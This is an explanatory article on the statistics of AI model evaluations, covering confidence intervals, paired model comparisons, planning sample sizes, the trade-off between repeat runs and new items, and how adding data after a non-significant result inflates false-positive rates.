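# Fixing the sample size in advance or adding data after a wide confidence interval in AI model evaluations

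## Evaluation scores, confidence intervals and the two policies

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks and a scoring rule marks each attempt. Developers run evaluations to compare models, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them to look for dangerous capabilities. The main result is usually one number, such as the percentage of tasks solved. A different selection of tasks would have given a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval indicates how different it might have been. Sometimes the interval is too wide to answer the question that the evaluation was meant to answer. The evaluator can then often collect more data, because the model is still available and there are often more tasks to use. Statisticians have studied whether and how to do this since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and others developed methods for wartime quality control that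 did not fix the sample size in advance. Medical researchers later adopted these methods for clinical trials.

### From a score to an interval

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation, such as a multiple-choice question that a model answers in seconds or a software repair that takes dozens of steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks (published sets of items with a scoring rule) and describes a benchmark's items as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds the statistics of evaluation on this idea. It treats the items as random draws from an unseen pool and uses the model's score on them to estimate the true value, which is the average score the model would reach over the whole pool. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* used random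 sampling even in part. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for bias in how the benchmark's makers chose them.

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 60%. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score and the true value over many repeats of the evaluation, each with 200 new questions. For questions marked right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 53% to 67%. The *half-width* is the distance from the score to either end, here 6.8 points, and is the "plus or minus" figure often reported with a score. Because n is under a square root, halving the half-width takes four times as many questions,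 so a score of 60% would require 800 questions to reach plus or minus 3.4 points.

*Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 items each, in which they knew the true accuracy. Coverage under the usual formula fell well below its stated level at the smaller sizes. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model answers every question correctly or every question incorrectly, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. Coverage was better with the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, and with the Bayesian *credible interval*, which contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior (a distribution that describes what the evaluator assumed beforehand).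 With 200 items and scores near the middle of the scale, the usual formula is accurate enough for the arithmetic that follows.

A *repeat run* is a further attempt by the same model at the same item; some tools call it an epoch. A model may pass an item once and fail it the next time, because models usually generate text with a random element. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment as causes of variation. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into a part from the choice of items and a part from this randomness in the answers. Repeat runs reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items, then compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

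Evaluations differ widely in how many items they use and how often they run each one. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, runs each of its 1,000 items three times and reports a standard error that includes variation between items and between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents (models that work through many steps with tools) attempt the same task repeatedly, and detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version. This design measures performance on that task, but not across a range of tasks. For the same total number of runs, adding new items gives more information about the item pool than repeating old ones, so 400 items with one run each are more informative than 200 items with two runs each.

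### Two models, 200 questions

Let models A and B answer the same 200 questions once each, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 100 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 50 |

A scores 60% and B scores 65%. Only one model is right on 50 of the questions (25%). B is right on 30 of those and A on 20, which produces B's lead of 5 points.

The standard error of this lead is calculated from the differences on each question, as Miller recommends when models answer the same questions. The difference is +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 20 and zero on the other 150. Its variance is 0.25 − 0.05², and dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for B's lead therefore runs from roughly −2 to 12. An evaluator who treated the two scores as separate samples would get a standard error of 4.8 points and a half-width of 9.5 instead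 of 6.9. Pairing the scores by question helps because questions that are easy for both models, or hard for both, cancel out.

A disagreement rate of 25% is realistic, if perhaps a little high for two strong models. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and on 17% to 32% of those in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. These figures are upper bounds on the disagreement rate used here, since two different answers can both be wrong.

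The interval from −2 to 12 includes zero. A significance test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of no difference exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero, so B's lead is not statistically significant. However, *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for testing the memory of AI agents, states that an interval containing zero establishes neither equality nor equivalence. Here, a 12-point advantage for B, which would matter a great deal to a customer, fits the data about as well as a 2-point advantage for A.

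Two rates describe how such a procedure behaves over many evaluations. The *false-positive rate* is how often it reports a difference when there is none. This rate is about 5% for an evaluator who looks once, at the end, and reports a difference whenever the 95% interval excludes zero. *Power* is how often the procedure detects a true difference of a stated size. If B really were 5 points better, a comparison on 200 questions with this much disagreement would detect it only about 30% of the time, so the evaluator in the example was more likely than not to get an inconclusive interval. With 400 questions, power rises to a little over 50%.

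Some comparisons remain uncertain even with far larger samples. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The narrowest of them was 0.8 points. Chandrahas had only overall accuracies and could not pair the models' answers to each question, so a paired analysis might well find fewer non-significant gaps.

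### Committing to a sample, or looking and adding

Under the first policy, the evaluator commits to a larger sample before the run, say 400 or 800 questions instead of 200, and analyses the data once, after collecting all of it. Standard formulas give the number of questions needed for a target interval width or power, and the evaluator can pre-register the plan. The drawback is that the evaluator has to run the full sample even when the first 200 questions would have been enough.

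The second policy is to run 200 questions, look at the interval, and then decide whether to add more. Every evaluation has a *stopping rule*, which determines when data collection ends, but under this policy the evaluator may never have written it down. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when an evaluator uses the results so far to decide whether to continue, without adjusting the analysis. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses "peeking" for repeatedly checking results during collection and acting on them, and warns that this invalidates the standard reading of confidence intervals.

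Evaluators add data for different reasons. In *result-driven extension*, they add data because of where the estimate falls, either because the interval includes zero or because the model they favor is behind. In *width-driven extension*, they add data because the interval is wider than some target, regardless of where the estimate falls.

Either reason can lead an evaluator with the results above to run 200 more questions from the same pool. Suppose one evaluator wants to announce that B is better, and notices that if the lead stays at 5 points, an interval on 400 questions will run from about 0.1 to 9.9 and just exclude zero. Another set out to measure the difference to within 5 points in either direction, has a half-width of 6.9, and calculates that 400 questions will reduce it to 4.9. After running the extra questions, they have identical data and, if they use the same formula, identical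 intervals.

What separates them is what each would have done had the first 200 questions come out differently:

| Result on the first 200 questions | 95% interval for B's lead | Extends because the interval includes zero | Extends because the half-width exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leads by 5, models disagree on 25% | −1.9 to 11.9 | runs 200 more | runs 200 more |
| B leads by 7, models disagree on 25% | 0.1 to 13.9 | stops and reports a lead | runs 200 more |
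| B leads by 2, models disagree on 10% | −2.4 to 6.4 | runs 200 more | stops and reports the interval |

In the second row, a slightly luckier draw produces a significant result, so the first evaluator stops collecting data. The second evaluator adds another 200 questions, which may shrink or increase the lead. The first evaluator's rule keeps favourable draws and adds data to unfavourable ones. The width rule does not favour either kind of draw in this example, because the half-width depends mainly on how often the models disagree and hardly at all on which of them is ahead. With 25% disagreement, the half-width is 6.9 points for a lead of zero and 6.8 for a lead of 10.

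The two reasons are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. An evaluator who says "the interval is too wide" may mean that it is wider than a figure they had in mind before the run, or that it is too wide to exclude zero. The second meaning depends on the result, since an interval with a half-width of 6.9 points excludes zero when the lead is 7 points but not when it is 5. An evaluator who never named a target width cannot easily show which one they meant.

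Evaluation software now offers stopping rules based on significance and on interval width. The framework from Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research includes both: "efficacy stopping" ends a comparison once the difference reaches significance, and "precision-based stopping" ends the evaluation of a single model once its interval is narrow enough. On a public leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, a target of plus or minus 2.5 points would have saved 80% of the evaluation cost. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling until a Bayesian credible interval is narrower than a user-set threshold or, as a fallback, until further data barely narrow it.

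### Why evaluators face this choice so often

In a clinical trial, recruiting another 200 patients may take years. An AI evaluator can run another 200 short questions on two models the same afternoon for little money, and so may be tempted to add data immediately when the interval is wide. Scores also arrive during the run, so an evaluator who watches them is looking at interim results, even without having decided to.

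Adding long agent tasks, by contrast, can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiled the fees for runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardised comparison of AI agents. One run on its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, cost a median of $163, and the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32. Adding 200 such tasks for both A and B would cost about $1,300 at the median run's average of $3.26 per task, and $12,800 at the highest price. Costs on newer benchmarks are similar. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports between $166 and $800 for one pass over 300 web tasks, depending on the agent and the model, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for one pass over a multimodal version of SWE-bench with the most expensive model it lists.

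High costs lead evaluators to start with small samples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost roughly $40,000 with only one run for each combination of agent software and model, according to Ndzomga. Small samples give wide confidence intervals, so evaluators feel pressure to add data, but their budgets make each addition a deliberate decision. They can also run out of test items. Bowyer and colleagues count 75 competitions in MLE Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and 15 problems in the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics contest. An evaluator who has used them all can add only repeat runs, which do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

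The evaluator also often has a stake in the answer. Developers test their own models and publish the scores. According to Miller, industry practice is to print the best score in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead is significant. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems of AI benchmarking. If a comparison on 200 questions gives an interval from −2 to 12, B's developer has a reason to add more questions, while A's developer could stop and report that the test found no significant difference.

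## Choosing the sample size before the run

An evaluator who fixes the sample size before seeing any scores can calculate it in two standard ways. Planning for precision starts from the widest confidence interval the evaluator would accept, and planning for power starts from the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect reliably. The two methods can give very different sample sizes. For models A and B in the example above, measuring the lead to within 5 points takes about 380 questions, while detecting a true lead of 3 points takes about 2,170.

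### Planning for a target width

With z = 1.96, the half-width of the 95% interval around a score p is h = z√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n, the number of items, gives:

n = z²p(1 − p)/h²

The evaluator does not know p before the run, but p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so a sample planned for a score of 50% is large enough for any other score. For a half-width of 10 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25/0.10² = 96.04, or 97 items rounded up. A half-width of 5 points needs 385 items, 2.5 points needs 1,537, and 1 point needs 9,604. An evaluator who has good reason to expect a score near 90% can plan with p = 0.9 and needs only 139 items for a half-width of 5 points.

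For a comparison on shared questions, the variance of the per-question differences replaces p(1 − p). For A and B that variance was 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475, so a half-width of 5 points requires 381 questions.

Both versions assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about the same text. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. An evaluator planning a test with grouped questions should consider the number of passages as well as the number of questions.

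### Planning to detect a difference

Suppose B's true lead is 3 points and the evaluator plans for a half-width of exactly 3 points. The observed lead will fall below 3 points about half the time, and whenever it does, the interval will include zero. Power is therefore only 50%. To reach 80%, the true lead has to be 2.80 standard errors away from zero. The first 1.96 of these are the distance an observed lead must reach to be significant. The other 0.84 are a margin for bad luck, because a normally distributed estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. This leads to the usual formula for the number of questions:

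n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences/(true difference)²

With 25% disagreement and a true lead of 3 points, the variance is 0.25 − 0.03² = 0.2491. The squared sum in brackets is about 7.85, so the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.2491/0.0009, or about 2,170 questions.

Without pairing, the evaluator would need almost twice as many questions. If A's true score is 60% and B's is 63%, two separate samples have a combined variance of 0.24 + 0.233 = 0.473, and the formula gives about 4,130 questions for each model. Pairing reduces this number because only disagreements add to the uncertainty about which model is ahead, and A and B disagree on only 25% of shared questions, compared with about 47% for two models with the same scores but unrelated strengths.

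| True lead to detect with 80% power | Shared questions, paired analysis | Questions per model, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 350 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,470 |
| 3 points | 2,170 | 4,130 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 37,500 |

*All rows assume that A's true score is 60% and, for the paired analysis, that the models disagree on 25% of questions.*

The same formula also gives the smallest lead that a sample of a given size can reliably detect. For the 200 questions in the example, that lead is almost 10 points, and their power to detect a true lead of 3 points was about 14%. An evaluator who had done this calculation first would have known that the run was unlikely to show which model was better if the two were close. Miller recommends the calculation for deciding whether an evaluation on a benchmark of fixed size is worth running.

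Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, less than half the figure above. Miller assumes that the evaluator can read the model's probability of answering correctly directly from its output, so there is no randomness from sampling a single answer. If each model gave one sampled answer per question, the same assumptions about difficulty would require about 3,880 questions. The number of questions needed therefore depends heavily on how much of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, and repeat runs can reduce that variance.

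### New items or repeat runs

Let a model's chance of passing item i be pᵢ. This chance varies from item to item, and the variance of pᵢ across the pool is the item variance. On any one run the model passes or fails, and the variance of that outcome is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Its average across the pool is the run variance. If the evaluator runs n items K times each and averages the results, the variance of the score is:

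(item variance + run variance/K)/n

This is the previous section's split of the variance between items and randomness in the answers. It follows from the law of total variance, a textbook result that Miller applied to language models in 2024, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes.

For pass-or-fail items, the item variance and the run variance always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's true average score. The item variance is the average of pᵢ² minus μ², and the run variance is μ minus the average of pᵢ², so the average of pᵢ² cancels in the sum. The planning formula for one run per item therefore needs only the expected score. The split between the two variances matters once the evaluator considers repeats. If the model had a 50% chance of passing every item, all the variance would come from the runs, and a repeat would be as good as a new item. Repeats would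 add nothing if the model always passed half the items and always failed the rest.

Miller's example, with chances of a correct answer spread evenly from 0% to 100%, lies between these extremes, with an item variance of 1/12 and a run variance of 1/6. With ten runs per item, the run variance contributes only 1/60, a fifth of the item variance, so further repeats hardly change the interval.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the variance came from the runs and how much from the problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs of a problem about 80% of the time, so there was little run variance to remove. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for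 the median model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Adding about 34 new problems, run once each, would narrow the median model's interval by the same amount.

In the same data, treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were unresolved. These measurements come from one benchmark, and the researchers set most models to a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Repeats would help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

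The pattern is similar for general-knowledge questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided a fixed budget of model calls on MMLU among questions, versions of the prompt and repeats. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The best division used all the available questions first and then varied the prompt. Making each call three times, on the same budget, produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

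Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of run variance. In a true-or-false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, setting the temperature to zero turns every chance into either 0% or 100%. This removes the run variance but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no smaller than before. The evaluator would also be measuring the model at a setting that its users may not choose.

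The case for repeats is much stronger when the evaluator compares two similar models. Item variance then depends on the *difference* between their chances of passing each item, which can vary little if the same items are hard for both. Randomness in the answers does not cancel in this way. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run variance usually exceeded item variance in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error due to randomness in the answers. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a lead typically had to be 8 points to be significant with one run per problem. Averaging over many runs reduced the required lead to between 2 and 4 points.

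These results are compatible with those from LeetCode because Zhou and colleagues studied the uncertainty of single scores, while Wang studied differences between models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang also found that the main source of variance changed with temperature, from item variance at 0.2 to run variance at 0.8.

Adding new questions, where an evaluator can get them, is still better than repeating runs on the same questions, because it takes fewer answers to reach the same precision. Suppose run variance makes up 80% of the variance of the difference between A and B, roughly as on MATH500. With four runs per question, the evaluator could detect a 3-point lead with about 870 questions instead of 2,170, but each model would have to produce about 3,480 answers instead of 2,170. The extra runs are worthwhile when questions are scarce or expensive to write.

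Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. The best number of runs per problem is the square root of (run variance × cost of a new problem)/(item variance × cost of a run). On their benchmark, repeats were worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem were ideal only when it cost about 88 times as much. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances, then spending most of the money on new problems. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and use disagreements between runs of the same task to set the width of the interval. When the repeats mostly agree, their method can give a narrower interval at the same confidence level.

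### When the sample is small

The planning formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few items, the approximation can be poor, and the evaluator also has to estimate the standard error from the same few results. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will answer all of 10 questions correctly about 35% of the time, and the usual 95% interval then has zero width. Across all possible outcomes, the usual interval contains the true accuracy only about 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval. With 100 questions, the usual interval also reaches 93%.

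Besides the easiest case, a single score from independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, with up to 300 questions in groups of five, and paired comparisons of two models. In the grouped case, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. The correction that Miller recommends for grouped questions gave too little coverage in small samples. In paired comparisons with few questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that were too narrow. They accept that the usual methods work well with thousands of items, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse in large samples. A planned sample of 30 or 50 items may therefore give a less precise estimate than the formula predicts.

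The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has to work with samples as small as 10 attempts when it tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

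The completion rate doubled, but with only ten attempts per checkpoint, the increase could easily be due to chance. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions that tends to be slightly too wide, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test compares the two rates directly by calculating the probability of a split at least this uneven if the nine successes were divided at random between the checkpoints. That probability, the p-value, is about 0.37, so a gap like this would not be unusual if the two checkpoints were equally good.

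If the true rates are 30% and 60%, about 40 attempts per checkpoint would have given 80% power. The variances of a single attempt are 0.21 and 0.24, so the calculation is 7.85 × 0.45/0.30². Fisher's test is conservative and would require nearly 50. With 10 attempts per checkpoint, it would detect this difference only about one time in eight. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, so raising the number of attempts from 10 to 40 for each checkpoint could take another 6 billion tokens in total.

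The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This is further evidence that it is the stronger of the two. For some decisions the exact rate matters little, because one success is enough to show that a model can carry out the attack under test conditions. Ten failures in ten attempts would have been much weaker evidence of safety, since the true success rate could still be up to about 31%.

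AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 out of 32 for the earlier checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April. This average includes progress made in attempts that ended partway, so an evaluator who plans to compare step counts may need fewer attempts than one who counts only full completions. Because all these attempts took place in the same simulated network, running forty per checkpoint would give a better estimate of how often the model completes "The Last Ones" but provide very little evidence about other networks.

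### When there are too few items

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, also had a wide interval for the same model, but the cause was a shortage of long tasks. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs an agent six times on each task in a large set, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

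Tasks far below a model's horizon contribute little to the estimate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take humans up to four minutes. It also succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its results on the very short tasks barely affected where the curve crosses 50%. For a model with a horizon of many hours, the useful sample is the handful of very long tasks.

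More runs of those tasks would help only slightly. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed tasks averages 50% and does not vary much, the item variance is about 0.167 and the run variance about 0.083. The total variance is then 0.25 with one run per task, 0.181 with six, and 0.167 with unlimited runs. Going from six runs to unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the success rate on such tasks by about 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%.

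AISI ran into a similar limit with its shorter cyber tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Repeating them would confirm that the model can do them, but AISI would need harder tasks to find where it begins to fail.

New tasks of this length are slow to produce. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, METR staff agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a problem and wrote that money alone would not solve it, because designing such tasks and timing human experts on them is hard. Collecting an incomplete set of human times for two of METR's existing task collections had taken several researcher-years. The staff also pointed out that much of the uncertainty comes from the task set, which all the models share. Differences between models can therefore be clearer than their overlapping intervals suggest, for the same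 reason that pairing helps in the comparison of A and B.

### Objections to a fixed sample

The sample-size formulas require a variance that the evaluator does not yet know. For a single pass-or-fail score, the variance is at most 0.25, so 385 items are enough for plus or minus 5 points whatever the result. For comparisons, Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired differences is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. An evaluator who knew only that A scores around 60% would have estimated a variance of 0.24 for the comparison with B, instead of the actual 0.2475, and planned about 2,090 questions instead of 2,170. This rule of thumb comes from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect and may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

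A wrong guess about the disagreement rate also does limited damage. If A and B disagreed on 35% of questions instead of 25%, the planned 2,170 questions would have 66% power instead of 80%. The interval would be wider than intended, but its coverage would still be correct. The evaluator has to choose the difference to be detected rather than guess it. It should be the smallest lead that would affect a decision. An evaluator who enters the lead they hope to see will often end up with too small a sample.

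A benchmark may have too few items. With 25% disagreement, an evaluator needs 2,170 questions to reliably detect a 3-point lead, and 500 questions are enough to detect only a lead of about 6 points. An evaluator who has 500 questions and needs to detect the smaller lead will have to combine benchmarks, use repeat runs or write new items. New items can be very expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by lawyers, which cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. Wang considers the argument that very hard tasks make up for small samples because a model cannot solve them by guessing. One solution to an important open problem would be impressive, but models usually fail such problems, and the evaluator learns little from the failures. Once models solve some of them, the ordinary rules about sample size apply again.

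The limit is less severe if the evaluator only wants to know the model's average on the benchmark itself. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, gives the standard correction. When an evaluator samples M of a benchmark's N items at random, the correction multiplies the variance due to the choice of items by 1 − M/N, so that variance reaches zero when the sample includes every item. For a 500-item benchmark and a model that always gives the same answers, this reduces the sample needed for plus or minus 5 points from 385 items to 218. But the resulting interval describes only those 500 items, and a customer or regulator usually cares about other tasks.

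The last objection is that fixing the sample size in advance can waste data. If B's true lead were 15 points, the first 200 questions would be enough to detect it about 99% of the time, and a plan for 2,170 would use more than ten times as many. The extra cost may be trivial with short questions, but at $3.26 per agent task, the average for the median run in Ndzomga's data, running both models on 2,170 tasks would cost about $14,000. The additional data would narrow the interval for the lead from plus or minus 6.6 points to plus or minus 2.0. They would also reduce the risk of exaggerating the difference, which small samples tend to do when they happen to reach significance. But an evaluator who only needs to know which model is better could have stopped far earlier. Adaptive methods allow this, provided that the evaluator sets the stopping rule before the run.

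## Adding data because of where the result falls

B's lead of 5 points on 200 questions was not significant. An evaluator who wants a significant result and set no stopping rule beforehand runs 200 more questions, pools all 400 and tests again at the same 5% level. Although the new questions are as good as the old and the pooled estimate is more precise than the first, the evaluator has had two chances to find a significant lead, and would have stopped if the first test had been significant.

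### Two looks instead of one

Suppose A and B are equally good across the whole pool, and 1,000 evaluators each compare them on a different set of 200 questions. About 50 find a significant difference and stop. The other 950 each add 200 questions and test again, and about 33 of them find a significant difference. About 83 of the 1,000 evaluators therefore report a difference that does not exist, so the false-positive rate is about 8.3% instead of 5%.

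If all 1,000 had gone straight to 400 questions, only about 50 would have reported a difference. These would have been the same 33 who reported one only after adding data, plus 17 of the 50 who stopped early. The other 33 who stopped early would have lost their significant result if they had collected more data.

Those 83 evaluators also each report a 95% interval that misses the true value of zero, so the intervals' coverage falls to 91.7%.

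In the example, B has to lead by about 4.8 points on the new 200 questions to make the pooled result significant. This happens about 9% of the time if the models are equal and a little over half the time if B is really 5 points better. A significant result after the extension is therefore still evidence for B, but weaker evidence than the 5% level implies.

### More looks, and looks without end

The false-positive rate rises with every further look. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe calculated the rates in 1969 for a researcher who tests after each of several equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce their figures, which the table compares with the rates for tests on entirely separate data:

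| Number of looks | False-positive rate, growing sample | False-positive rate, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The false positive rates for a growing sample are lower because each test reuses all the earlier data. They still rise because adding data changes which comparisons are significant, as Szucs (2016) explains in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*. At any one sample size, 5% of comparisons with no real difference are significant, but a researcher who stops at the first significant result collects false positives from every round. McPherson showed in 1974 that testing ten times keeps the overall rate at 5% if each test uses a threshold of 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential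 analysis*.

The 1969 figures in the table are for normally distributed data, but pass-or-fail results behave similarly. If A and B are equally good, each question that only one of them answers correctly is like a fair coin toss. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated 10,000 series of fair coin tosses, testing after every toss, and nearly all the results matched the 1969 paper's exact rates to the first significant figure.

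Psychologists took up the problem after *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated several common research practices, with 15,000 samples for each. In one simulation, a researcher compares two groups of 20 people and, if the difference is not significant, adds 10 people to each group and tests once more. This raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. When the researcher could also choose between two outcome measures, the rate was 14.4%. An AI evaluator who can report either of two metrics has much the same choice.

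They also simulated researchers who kept testing until they had 50 people per group:

| First test at | Test after every new person per group | Test after every 5 | Test after every 10 | Test after every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per group | 22.1% | 17.0% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| 20 per group | 16.3% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Starting with 20 people reduces the false-positive rate because the sample then grows only 2.5-fold instead of fivefold. The rate depends on the proportion by which the sample grows between looks, not on the number of observations, so doubling from 200 to 400 questions gives the same 8.3% as doubling from 2,000 to 4,000. An evaluator who first tests at 200 questions and then after every 10 more, up to 500, is following the schedule in the lower left cell at ten times the scale and should expect a rate of about 16%.

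An evaluator who can keep adding data and testing without limit is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect. After enough new data, the early results hardly affect the total. If the sample grows a hundredfold, the correlation between the old and new test statistics is only 0.1, so the new test has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false positive. With infinitely many such chances, a false positive will occur. The same is true of any stricter threshold that stays fixed. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that a test with no set end cannot use a constant threshold for significance, although it can come arbitrarily close to one.

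The false positive rate approaches 100% slowly as researchers keep testing and adding data. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, simulated 10,000 experiments with no true effect, starting with 8 observations per group and adding 4 at a time until the result was significant or the groups reached 1,000. After up to 249 tests each, 43% of the experiments had produced a false positive.

A benchmark runs out of questions long before this, but an evaluator can keep repeating runs until the budget runs out. If the evaluator wrongly counts each run as a new question, the calculated standard error shrinks towards zero, while the lead settles at the difference between the models on those 200 questions. That difference is almost never exactly zero, even when the models are equally good across the whole pool, so enough repeat runs will almost always make it significant.

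### Extending only after a near miss

Reinagel, a neurobiologist, considers the unlimited version unrealistic. In three-quarters of those simulated experiments, the researcher added more data after seeing an interim p-value above 0.9, which indicates almost no difference. Because mice cost money, a researcher would more plausibly add a few when the p-value was just above 0.05 and otherwise give up. Reinagel simulated this too, again starting with 8 per group and adding 4 at a time, but only while the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, up to a maximum of 32. The false-positive rate was 6.25%.

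The increase is small because few experiments are eligible for extension. If there is no true effect, 5% of first tests have a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. New data are more likely to shrink a chance difference than to enlarge it, so no more than about half of these tests should become significant. The false positive rate should therefore stay below 7.5%, and it did in all of Reinagel's simulations of this rule.

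The 5-point lead in the example has a p-value of about 0.16, which is outside Reinagel's window. An evaluator who doubles the sample once whenever the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, and otherwise stops, has a false-positive rate of about 6.8%, compared with 8.3% for one who extends after every non-significant result.

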